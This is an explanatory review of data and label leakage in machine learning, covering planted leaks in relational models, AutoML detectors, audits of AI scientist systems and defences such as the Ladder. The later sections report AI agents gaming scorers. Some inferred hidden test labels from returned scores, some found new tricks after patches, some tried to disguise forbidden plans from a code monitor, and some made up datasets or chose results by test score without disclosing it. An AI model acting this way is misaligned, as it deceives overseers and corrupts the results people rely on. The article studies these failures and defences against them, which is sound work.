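In two papers from September 2026, overlapping teams at the software company SAP tested whether a program could find and remove such columns by itself. Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) used five tasks in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*. Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) used 13 tasks and five model configurations in a larger study with the same main title.

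Both studies used foundation models, which are trained in advance on many other datasets. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that such a model receives the labelled rows of a new dataset together with the rows to predict, and makes its predictions in a single pass without training on the new data. At the bank, the labelled rows, called support rows, would be past loans, and the rows to predict, called query rows, would be new applications.

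In the five-task study, an encoder called Griffin samples records up to two links away from each row and condenses them into 512 numbers. A second model, TabPFN, then uses the support rows' numbers and labels to predict the query rows' labels. Neither model changes during the experiment.

### Twenty planted columns

The researchers computed 20 columns from the labels. They put 14 in the target table (the one with the rows to predict), three in a table one link away, and three in a table two links away. Some were exact copies of the label, others matched it 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and one covered only half the rows. Several were text columns, including one with a revealing name but meaningless codes as values. To compare distances fairly, they also tested the same three designs at each distance separately.

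They added these columns to the support rows only. This imitates the bank's first day with a new model, when past loans have collection calls and new applications have none. The 13-task study included a control with the planted columns in both support and query rows, as in an ordinary held-out test. In that control, leaks in the target table raised scores considerably.

### A leak that lowers the score

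Both studies report macro-F1. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 give 0.62. Macro-F1 calculates F1 for each class in turn and averages the results. A model that gives every row the same answer has an F1 of 0 for the other class, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5.

The largest drop in the five-task study came on user-ignore, the task of predicting which users of the events app will ignore invitations. F1 was 0.722 without a leak, and 0.470 both with three leaking columns in the target table and with all 20 columns.

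A leak normally raises a score, but here the query rows lack the planted columns. In the support rows, these columns match the label better than anything else does, so the model relies on them and gives less weight to the user's history. It then has little to base its predictions on when the columns are missing.

This may not be the whole explanation, because adding a single column that leaks nothing also lowered F1 on user-ignore. That column kept the true label with probability 0.5 and otherwise reversed it, which makes its values random for a yes-or-no label. The model may handle a column badly when only the support rows have it. In the 13-task study, four of the five configurations fell to an F1 of about 0.476 on this task with all 20 columns, which suggests that they gave every user the same answer.

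Target-table leaks also lowered F1 from 0.626 to 0.530 on user-repeat, another task from the events app, and from 0.500 to 0.435 on study-outcome, which concerns clinical trials. Scores on two e-commerce tasks did not change, but the models were already predicting the same answer for nearly every row.

Leaks one or two links away had little effect on average, but this doesn't show that distant leaks are harmless, because the encoder often didn't receive them. In several of the 13 tasks, the linked record was not dated before the prediction time, so the filter excluded it. On study-outcome, the column two links away averaged the labels of several trials and agreed with the correct label only about 65% of the time.

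One of the 13 tasks, searchstream-click, may have had a leak before the researchers planted any. All five configurations scored 1.000 on its supposedly clean data, although the model that Gu and colleagues tested on it had a ROC AUC of only 0.559. Upendra and colleagues do not explain the perfect score. The task also strongly affects the averages. With one of the encoders, target-table leaks changed F1 by an average of −0.115 with this task included and −0.052 without it.

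### How the detector chooses columns

The detector looks for columns with an unusually strong influence on predictions. It doesn't know which columns the researchers planted, and it works in five steps:

1. Fit a simple linear classifier to the encoder's output, as a stand-in for TabPFN.
2. Take a validation row, replace all its encoded values with zeros, and restore them gradually, measuring at 12 points how strongly the classifier's preference for its chosen answer responds to each column.
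3. Multiply each column's average response by its real value to get its contribution. This method is called integrated gradients.
4. Combine the column's average contribution over all rows with its average over the 10% of occurrences where it matters most.
5. Compare the result with other columns of the same type in the same table, and flag the column if it stands out far enough.

In symbols, the contribution of column c in step 3 is

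x_c × average of ∂F(αx)/∂x_c as α goes from 0 to 1,

where x holds the encoded values and F is the classifier's margin between its chosen answer and the best alternative.

In the five-task study, the cutoff in step 5 depends on the number of columns. With 125 columns, it is about 3.35 standard deviations above the typical column's score. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a clean database would cause a false alarm in about one run in 20, but the events database caused 17 false alarms in a single run.

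### What removal cost

After each run, the researchers removed every flagged column from both support and query rows and predicted again:

| Task | Planted columns | F1 without leak | F1 with leak | F1 after removal | Columns removed | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| user-ignore | None | 0.722 | – | 0.622 | 17 | 0 |
| user-ignore | 3 in target table | 0.722 | 0.470 | 0.612 | 19 | 3 |
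| user-ignore | All 20 | 0.722 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 23 | 9 |
| user-repeat | None | 0.626 | – | 0.552 | 17 | 0 |
| user-repeat | 3 in target table | 0.626 | 0.530 | 0.566 | 19 | 3 |
| user-repeat | All 20 | 0.626 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 24 | 10 |
| study-outcome | 3 in target table | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.434 | 2 | 2 |
| study-outcome | All 20 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.443 | 5 | 5 |

On clean user-ignore data, the detector removed 17 legitimate columns and lowered F1 by 0.100. A company that doesn't know whether its database has a leak would risk this loss every time it ran the detector.

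With three leaks in user-ignore, the detector found all three (recall 1.0), but 16 of its 19 flags were wrong (precision 0.16). F1 recovered to 0.612, almost the same as when the detector needlessly removed columns from clean data. It therefore seems that removing the leaks worked and that most of the remaining loss came from removing good columns. With all 20 leaks, the detector missed 11 (recall 0.45, precision 0.39), which was enough to keep F1 at 0.470.

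On study-outcome, the detector raised no false alarms but missed one of the three leaks. The missed leak, which it had ranked sixth, was an exact numerical copy of the label. F1 stayed at 0.434 and returned to the clean level only when the researchers removed all three leaks themselves.

Small differences in these scores mean little. In another study-outcome run, the detector flagged no columns, yet the score "after removal" was 0.016 lower. The user-repeat test has only 246 rows, so its recovery to 0.622 with half the leaks still in place may be partly due to chance.

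The 13-task study used a simpler cutoff that flags the top 10% of columns. This cutoff always raises false alarms on clean data, about a dozen in a database with 125 columns. For target-table leaks, precision averaged 0.36 and recall 0.72. In one user-repeat run, the detector removed all three leaks but also ten good columns, and the score got worse.

The detector's ranking was more useful than the automatic removal. A person who checked only the five highest-ranked columns would have found at least one leak in 88% of the runs with target-table leaks. The researchers also tried measuring the effect of removing each column, which takes a separate run per column. This ranked target-table leaks slightly better, with an AUPRC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the detector and 0.05 for a random order. Neither method ranked leaks in linked tables much better than chance.

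Support-row leaks can also make the wrong model look best. In the 13-task study, target-table leaks reversed the outcome of 14 of 24 comparisons between the baseline and another configuration. On study-outcome, the baseline beat a version with a different prediction model by 0.115 on clean data and lost to it by 0.170 with the leak.

### A strong predictor or a leak

Commercial AutoML tools use similar rules on single tables. DataRobot's *Data quality checks* describes a score for how well each column predicts the label by itself. The software warns about columns that score above 0.85 and by default removes those above 0.975 (ROC AUCs of about 0.93 and 0.99). According to *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, Driverless AI warns at a ROC AUC of 0.8 but removes a column only above 0.999. DataRobot would therefore remove a column with a ROC AUC of 0.99 by default, while Driverless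 AI would keep it. Kumo, which sells relational models, tells users that a column with far more influence than any other is a telltale sign of leakage.

A high cutoff can miss nearly all the leaking columns. In *PaMIR*, a benchmark of public loan data, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) once dropped any column with a ROC AUC above 0.95. In the records of the lender Bondora, this rule caught only one of 31 columns whose values became known after the outcome. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly, with a ROC AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 legitimate columns.

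A lower cutoff would catch more leaks, but it would also remove good predictors. The benchmark keeps one such predictor, Bondora's own estimate of each borrower's default risk, because Bondora made the estimate when it issued the loan. Suppose the bank has a similar column called "risk grade". The column is legitimate if staff assigned the grade on the day of application, but it is a leak if they lowered the grade whenever a borrower missed a payment. Both histories could produce the same numbers in the table, so no calculation on those numbers can distinguish them without availability records like LeakBench's.

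Upendra and colleagues ran into this difficulty with real columns from a database of sales orders. Adding fields that serve as prediction targets in other tasks lowered the model's F1 by 0.235 when it predicted an order's delivery terms. After automatic removal, F1 was 0.252 below the original score. The researchers could not say which of those fields were leaks, because that depends on when each value is available.

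Availability records can be wrong too, and statistics can sometimes reveal the mistake. A bank knows a loan's length when it grants the loan, so a reviewer would probably approve that column. But in a set of US small-business loans, Liashkov and colleagues found that 3.6% of loans defaulted when the recorded length was a multiple of 12 months, compared with 87.7% of the rest. Loans that ran to term kept their original length in whole years, while the length recorded for defaulted loans is probably how long they lasted. The benchmark now drops the column and tests other datasets for the same pattern.

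## Audits of AI scientist systems: leakage missing from the final report

Liashkov and colleagues could find the misleading loan lengths because they had the data. Readers of a research paper often have only the paper. Systems known as AI scientists can now propose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. A few of their papers have passed peer review, with varying amounts of human help.

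In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: picking easy benchmarks, leaking data, reporting only flattering metrics, and choosing results by their test scores. They then measured how well a language model could find these faults from a system's generated paper alone, and from the paper with its logs and code. The study used language models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

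### A task with no answers to remember

With a public dataset, a high score could mean that the language model memorised the answers during pretraining. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task in which each row is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts a sequence only if it meets all of several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The system has to build a model that learns the rule from labelled examples.

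For the leakage test, the researchers made 20,000 training rows, 5,000 validation rows and 10,000 test rows. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all three sets or only in the validation and test sets. A model that has learned the rule perfectly gets every reversed label wrong, so with 20% reversed it scores 80%. Nothing in a sequence shows whether its label is reversed, so a model that doesn't use the test labels can beat that score on the full test set only slightly, by luck.

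One Agent Laboratory run scored close to the ceiling. A fifth of the labels in its validation and test rows were wrong, so a model that predicted every true label would score about 80% on them. The run's model scored 79.8% on those rows and 99.6% on the training rows, where all the labels were correct.

The prompt gave the ceiling as the best known result and asked for an improvement, so an obedient system had a reason to cheat. The instructions put the test labels off limits, but the systems must have had access to them, because they computed test accuracies themselves.

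### Forty runs and no leak

There were four combinations of noise level and affected sets. The text of the paper gives four runs of each per system, but the tables list five:

| | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Test accuracy above the ceiling | 1 | 5 |
| Runs in which the researchers found leakage | 0 | 0 |
| Runs on a subset of the data or on data the system made up | 2 | 5 |

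The six scores above the ceiling had a different cause. The AI Scientist v2 reached 100% in three runs and 97.5% in a fourth, probably because it had replaced the noisy data with clean data of its own. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71% on a subset of the benchmark. In a subset of 1,000 test rows, the share of reversed labels would typically vary by about 1.4 points, so a score of 71% would not be unusual.

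Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in a run that scored 66%, below the ceiling. The researchers couldn't tell this from the score and learned the reason from the logs. Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the change of data, and some of the papers from The AI Scientist v2 didn't either. These runs don't count as leakage, but readers who trust the reported accuracy are still misled.

The result is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks. With no leaks in 20 runs, a system's true rate could still be as high as 17%. The ceiling also catches small leaks only when the model is already good. Suppose a model would score a without a leak, and it memorises the labels of a fraction f of the test rows. Its accuracy is then about

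f + (1 − f)a,

which exceeds a ceiling c only if f is greater than (c − a)/(1 − a). With a ceiling of 80%, a model that would honestly score 78% exceeds it after memorising just over 9% of the test rows. A model that would score 50% has to memorise more than 60% of them. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, so a moderate leak in those runs could have stayed under the ceiling.

The online summary of *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025), a talk by Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the paper, states that the systems peek at test data during training. The counts in the paper contradict this.

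### Choosing what to report by its test score

Luo and colleagues found that test scores influenced which experiment the systems chose. They list this as a separate fault, post-hoc selection bias, but it is also validation leakage, because the test rows influence which model a system presents in its paper.

For each of 20 research projects, the researchers took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version with only the test scores reversed, so the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. Each system's selection step chose from each version ten times, giving 200 choices per condition. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both versions.

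The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best validation score 82% of the time in the original version and 31.5% of the time after the reversal. It never chose the candidate with the worst validation score in the original version, but chose it 49% of the time after the reversal gave that candidate the best test score. Agent Laboratory changed less: it chose the candidate with the best validation score 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after, and the one with the worst score 1% of the time before and 10% after.

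Some of this shift could be reasonable caution, since a candidate with excellent validation results and terrible test results may have a bug. But caution doesn't explain why The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst validation results half the time. The experiment doesn't show how much selection inflates a typical paper's score, because validation and test scores usually agree much more closely than they did here.

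The leak is in the software that compares the experiments, so the individual scripts could all be free of leaks. A checker like MLE-STAR's, which reads one script at a time, would then find nothing to correct.

The other two faults, in how the systems chose benchmarks and metrics, have less to do with leakage. Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it chose any. Easy benchmarks made up 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it could see the best known scores and 18% when it could not. Neither system seemed to choose metrics because they made its results look better, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the prompt listed first.

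### The paper alone, and the paper with its records

To test an auditor, Luo and colleagues collected 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. They had no natural examples of leakage, so they edited the code of existing projects to put the test rows into the training set, and changed the logs to match. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given a separate prompt for each fault and answered yes or no with reasons.

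| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30% |

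Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the leaky projects and 56% of the clean ones. Random guessing would flag 50% of each, so the auditor did no better than chance at detecting leakage.

For leakage, the researchers' method may have guaranteed that result. They describe changing the code and logs but not the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, no auditor could have found the leak in the text. An auditor can sometimes detect a leak from a real paper, for instance when the paper describes a random split of dated records.

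Still, the comparison is realistic in one respect, because a paper can describe a correct split while the code does something else. A finished paper may also leave out discarded experiments, the scores used to choose between them, changes of dataset and even basic results. In the leakage test, The AI Scientist v2 reported no training or validation accuracy in any of its 20 runs, and Agent Laboratory reported validation accuracy in only 12. Without these numbers, a reader can't look for a suspicious gap between validation and test scores. The Everesteer researchers could show that agents had overclaimed only because they held hidden labels to check the claims against.

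The 80% accuracy also overstates how useful the auditor would be where leaks are rarer, because half of the projects in the sample leaked. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted papers had a leak of this kind. The auditor would flag about 42 of them, along with 209 of the 950 clean papers, so only about one in six flagged papers would have a leak. A journal could use such an auditor to decide which papers a person should check, but not to reject papers automatically.

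The planted leak was also blatant. The auditor's instructions were to check whether test data entered training, feature extraction or tuning, and whether the system used the test set only once. Like MLE-STAR's prompts, they did not cover whether each column would be available at prediction time. The study's only comparison is between the paper and the full package, so it can't show whether the logs or the code helped more. The printed prompt for detecting selection by test score ends with a question about "data leakage" instead, which may have lowered accuracy on that problem if the researchers used the prompt as printed.

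A newer auditor still raised many false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an auditor on code for scientific calculations and used scientists' own numerical tests to decide which programs were defective. In one condition, the auditor flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. The defects included errors of any kind, not just leaks. Some programs counted as defective may have been correct, because an independent review had found mistakes in the tests.

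Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for papers written by AI systems. The need for this seems to have grown since. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (December 2026), a study with US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. This is not a leakage rate, because an integrity defect need not be a leak.

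### A simulation that contained its own answer

Some errors stay hidden even when the split is correct and every script does what the paper describes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, which also reported the agent that called its grader 128 times, gives an example. The researchers turned 100 published studies into tasks, withheld the findings, and ran eight combinations of language model and agent software on each. In one of the 800 runs, the model MiniMax-M3 worked on classifying waveforms (signals that change over time).

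The agent simulated its own waveforms with a formula for a pulse that rises and then decays:

V(t) = A(e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁)).

It gave each class its own range for the height A and for the times τ₁ and τ₂, then added noise. A neural network had to identify the class from the waveform. The agent then tried several improvements. In the most effective one, it fitted the same formula to each noisy waveform and gave the network the smooth curve instead. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%.

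The agent treated its gain of 28.8 points as confirmed because the published study had reported the same gain, but the gain came from how the agent had made the data. It had defined the classes by their decay times, and fitting the formula recovered those times. Suppose one class has decay times between 10 and 12 milliseconds and another between 20 and 22. Fitting the formula averages out the noise and might return 11.3 for a particular waveform, which identifies it as the first class.

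The researchers call this a data leak, but it is debatable whether it is label leakage in the strict sense. The fit uses only the waveform, so someone could run it on a new signal without knowing the class. However, they would not have the exact formula behind every signal or a guarantee that the classes differ in its parameters. The agent had both because it wrote the simulation. Whether or not this counts as label leakage, the experiment provides little evidence about real waveforms, which may not follow the formula and whose classes may overlap.

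The match with the published figure is also poor evidence. The agent compared its result with that figure, so it evidently had access to it, and it controlled the noise and the parameter ranges. It could have arrived at settings that reproduced the figure without deliberately cheating.

In another run, an agent fitted its model directly to the published answers, adjusting six parameters until the model reproduced the temperatures at which a material decomposes with each of four ions. It then presented the agreement, to within about 0.1 degrees, as support for a physical mechanism. Close agreement was almost inevitable with six parameters and only four numbers to match. An automatic grader compared the agent's conclusion with the published one and scored it 0.9 out of 1.

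The researchers used a language-model judge that could read each run's files and execute code. It classified 43.8% of the 800 runs as right for the wrong reason, a category that includes the waveform case but also hidden bugs and luck. It found circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69%. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts marked, and 85.4% of its labels were correct. For a single model call given only the transcript, the corresponding figures were 63.5% and 70.2%. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that records help, although the better judge also had a detailed checklist and more time.

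Auditors can miss problems even when they have the code. One agent submitted a program that contained a genuine search for the best error-correcting scheme, but by default the program skipped the search and returned a stored answer. An auditor who read the search function without checking whether it ran would have approved the program.

The final report sometimes contains the warning, but a reader who goes straight to the abstract can easily miss it. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw during its own review and did not correct it.

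### What shuffled data can and cannot expose

An auditor can also rerun the agent on altered data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), from Berkeley and Microsoft Research, introduces two checks of this kind. The agent receives a dataset and a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin get more red cards, and answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

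The researchers ran the agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a version with each column shuffled separately. Shuffling keeps each column's values but breaks the relationships between columns, so the agent should find nothing. In both sets of runs, they made changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, or hinting that the answer was yes or no.

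The first check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The second measures how much the answers on real and shuffled data overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx,

where each f is the distribution of answers. Suppose the real answers are spread evenly from 40 to 60 and the shuffled ones evenly from 25 to 45. Each distribution then has a height of 1/20, and they share 5 points of the scale, so the overlap is 5/20 = 0.25. The researchers set the limit at 0.2, so this agent would fail.

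Of the 11 datasets tested, five passed both checks and five failed both. The other, on California schools, passed the first check with an average answer of 55.8 but failed the second with an overlap of 0.28. A user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes on any of the 11. Asking another agent how stable the answer was helped little, because its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual spread (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

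Rewolinski and colleagues did not test the checks on leaks, but their method suggests which leaks it would catch. Shuffling should expose a pipeline that produces a signal from pure noise. An agent that chose columns using all the labels before splitting the data would make the same mistake on the shuffled table and again find a relationship, so its answers on real and shuffled data would overlap. The same would happen if the agent computed postcode default rates over all the loans. The researchers saw a related error when the agent tried several statistical tests on shuffled data and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

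A leak that is already in the data would pass the shuffling test. Shuffling breaks the link between collection calls and default, so the agent would find a strong relationship in the real table and none in the shuffled one. The two sets of answers would hardly overlap, and a stronger leak would separate them further. The waveform simulation would also pass, because its classes really were related to its signals. Shuffling also destroys copied rows and the similarity between neighbouring days, so a random split that leaks through them would look harmless on the shuffled data.

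The permutation test in *bioLeak* treats a similar difference as a sign of a possible leak, but it could not separate good columns from leaking ones either. Rewolinski and colleagues added the shuffled data because an agent can reach the same biased conclusion every time. The comparison exposes a bias that persists when the data contain no signal, but a leaking column is itself a signal, so the comparison does not expose it.

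Replacing the column names could reveal a leak indirectly. An agent may exclude "collection calls" because it recognises that the column was recorded later, but include the same column when it is named "feature3", so its answers would differ between the two versions. The checks pool the answers from all versions, so someone would have to separate them to notice the difference.

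## Automated researchers that recovered labels from a scoring service

Rerunning an agent on shuffled data can't reveal labels that the agent got from another source. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, some agents got labels from the service that scored their work, even though the researchers had removed every label from the agents' machines.

In an April experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong language model using only a weaker model's answers. Leike, Sutskever and Wu were among the OpenAI researchers who first studied the problem, as a model of how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment's main task, a model predicts which of two chatbot replies is better. A small model labels the training examples,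 with many mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels.

### The share of the gap recovered

The score compares three accuracies on the test examples: the weak model's (A_weak), the strong model's after training on the true labels (A_true), and the strong model's after training with the proposed method (A_method). The share of the performance gap recovered is

(A_method − A_weak) / (A_true − A_weak).

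Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23. The agents, which shared findings and code on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. They worked a total of 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week, so the two groups did not put in equal effort.

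The agents could send their predictions for the test examples to a remote scorer as often as they liked, and each time it returned the share recovered. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high even if every agent behaved well.

### Agents that went after the labels

Some agents misbehaved by picking out the five test examples they were least sure of and inferring the true labels from the scores they received. In another case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

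Knowing five labels raises a score only a little. In a test set of 1,000 examples, correcting five answers raises accuracy by half a percentage point, which in the example above would add 0.025 to the share recovered. But nothing in the scorer's design would have stopped an agent from obtaining more labels.

Unlike most of the earlier leaks, this one came from agents making submissions in order to learn the labels. The Sonnet agents that split the futures data at random also reported inflated scores, but they were following a common habit and did nothing to find hidden labels. Someone who sees only a high score can't distinguish these two cases from each other or from a good method, but the transcript of the agent's work can show the difference.

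Telling an agent how to split the data may be enough to prevent an accidental leak, but an agent that is looking for labels may find another way to get them when one is blocked. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks they saw, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. On a coding task, for instance, agents were supposed to predict whether a program was correct, but they ran it against tests instead. This isn't strictly label leakage, because anyone could test a new program the same way, but it defeated the purpose of the research by making the weak model's labels irrelevant.

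*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, says the company detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. It doesn't explain how the company found them or how many there were, so it is hard to judge how many the company missed.

Tests on other data give better evidence of whether the agents' methods work. The best method, developed on the chat task, recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics task and 0.47 on the coding task, about double the human result for coding. Labels taken from the chat test could not have helped on either task, so the method itself must have had merit. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on the mathematics task but made results worse on the coding task. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

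### Why every score reveals something

A scorer calculates a score from the predictions and the true labels, so whoever sent the predictions can use the score to narrow down the labels. An ordinary score only rules out the combinations of labels that would have produced a different score, but a score of 100% reveals every label.

Accuracy on n yes-or-no labels can take n + 1 values, so one score carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits of information. For 1,000 labels that is about 10 bits, while the labels can hold up to 1,000 bits. Learning every label could therefore take 100 scores or more, but an agent can gain an advantage from far fewer. Withholding the label file stops an agent from reading the labels directly, but it can still infer them from scores.

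An honest search draws on the same information whenever it keeps the model with the higher score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied how far this can go in machine-learning competitions, where hundreds of participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If the organiser returns ordinary scores, the error on the leaderboard can grow in proportion to

√(k/n)

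for k submissions and n test rows. In a simulation with 4,000 random labels, a participant with no model at all used only the returned scores to climb the leaderboard. On 8,000 other rows, the same participant's predictions were no better than chance.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, η. For error rates, where lower is better, it works as follows:

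1. Start with a best error of infinity.
2. Measure the error of each new submission on the hidden rows.
3. If it is lower than the best error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, keep the old best.
5. Report the best error, whether or not it has changed.

With a margin of 0.01, four versions of the bank's loan model might get these replies:

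| Submission | Actual error on the hidden rows | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.221 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.214 | 0.22 |

The second and fourth models are better than any before them, but not by enough to change the number the bank gets. Changing the prediction for one loan out of 2,000 moves the error by only 0.0005, so it would rarely change that number.

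Let R be the error reported after t submissions, and m the lowest error that any of those submissions would have on new cases. Blum and Hardt prove that for any ε > 0,

P(|m − R| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

This holds however the participant chooses the submissions, as long as the replies are the participant's only source of information about the hidden labels. The best error can fall by η only about 1/η times, so most replies repeat the previous one and give the participant very little information. With a well-chosen margin, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the cube root of log(kn)/n. A hundred times as many submissions would multiply √(k/n) by ten but hardly change this figure.

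The guarantee is conservative, though. The formula requires roughly 350,000 test rows for 95% confidence that the reported error is within 5 points after 1,000 submissions, and few companies can set aside that many. The guarantee also covers only the best result so far, not the score of each submission.

Blum and Hardt therefore added a version that sets the margin automatically, to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. It has less theory behind it, but its scores stayed close to the truth in the simulation. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own scoring. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result shows mainly that the method does ordinary participants little harm.

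### What each protection costs

The Ladder's main drawback is that it hides small improvements. An agent that makes ten useful changes worth half a point each may discard all of them, because no single change passes a one-point margin.

Current agents may lose little from this. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude agents a version of the Ladder that reveals even less, only whether a model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents' models did at least as well on unseen data as models from agents that received full numerical scores. The agents seem to have been choosing between approaches that differed a lot, so they didn't need the exact numbers. With 5,000 validation rows, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the basic formula guarantees accuracy to within 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

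The agents with full scores hardly overfitted either when the prompt was neutral. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These agents had direct access to the examples, so the experiment doesn't test the Ladder against an agent that tries to extract labels from the Ladder's replies.

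It did produce another useful check, in which a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens, without seeing any validation data. The agent fell clearly short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only six of the other 64. A method that depends on stolen labels should fail in the same way, but five stolen labels among 1,000 would change the score too little for this check to detect.

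*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, the number of test rows the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share a forum are much like one participant with nine accounts. A company that runs all the agents itself can avoid needing the extra rows by keeping a single best score for the whole team.

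Limiting the number of submissions is simpler, but it deprives honest agents of feedback. In the April experiment, limits suppressed the tricks only when set at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and returned to the same tricks. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which according to Blum and Hardt gives no real protection on a dataset of ordinary size. With 4,000 rows, the rounding would have to be coarser than about 1.6 points.

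A second test set that no agent can query gives a trustworthy final score, but it uses up labelled rows. In the photo competition, Kaggle kept 8,400 of its 12,000 test rows for the final ranking. The scores that guide the search can still be inflated, so the agents may spend their time on the wrong models. The second set is also reliable for only one decision. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that excludes held-out results from the agents' memory and requires fresh held-out data if anyone uses those results to revise the method.

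Feedback can also include the answers themselves. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), on recordings of Quran recitation, the report of an agent's failures listed the expected answers. For the second study, the researchers removed those answers from the report and held back 107 cases for a final test that they ran themselves.

### The August 2026 follow-up

Anthropic's next experiment changed what agents submit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked on each behaviour, and the score measured how far a method moved the model towards a perfect result on three to five public benchmarks.

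Each agent submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions. A separate program ran the model on test examples that the agent never saw, and returned only overall scores. An agent therefore couldn't choose its answer to a particular example, which made inferring individual labels much harder. A further benchmark for each behaviour was stored under a user account whose files the agents had no permission to read.

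Before any training, one monitor read the agent's code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. A second monitor checked that the code matched the agent's written description. The scorer refused any method that had not passed these checks.

After the runs, a language model split the transcripts of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, into chunks and rated each chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a completed cheat). One chunk rated 4 or more was enough to flag a transcript, even if the attempt to cheat had failed. Opus 4.8 then read each flagged transcript in full to confirm the finding.

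This process identified cheating in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. Some fell into more than one category:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a luckier score. One called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
- In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved the code.

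None of these categories involves inferring labels from scores. The most common one is a form of validation leakage that remains possible as long as the scorer returns a number. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its behaviour, and it did so through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a best method.

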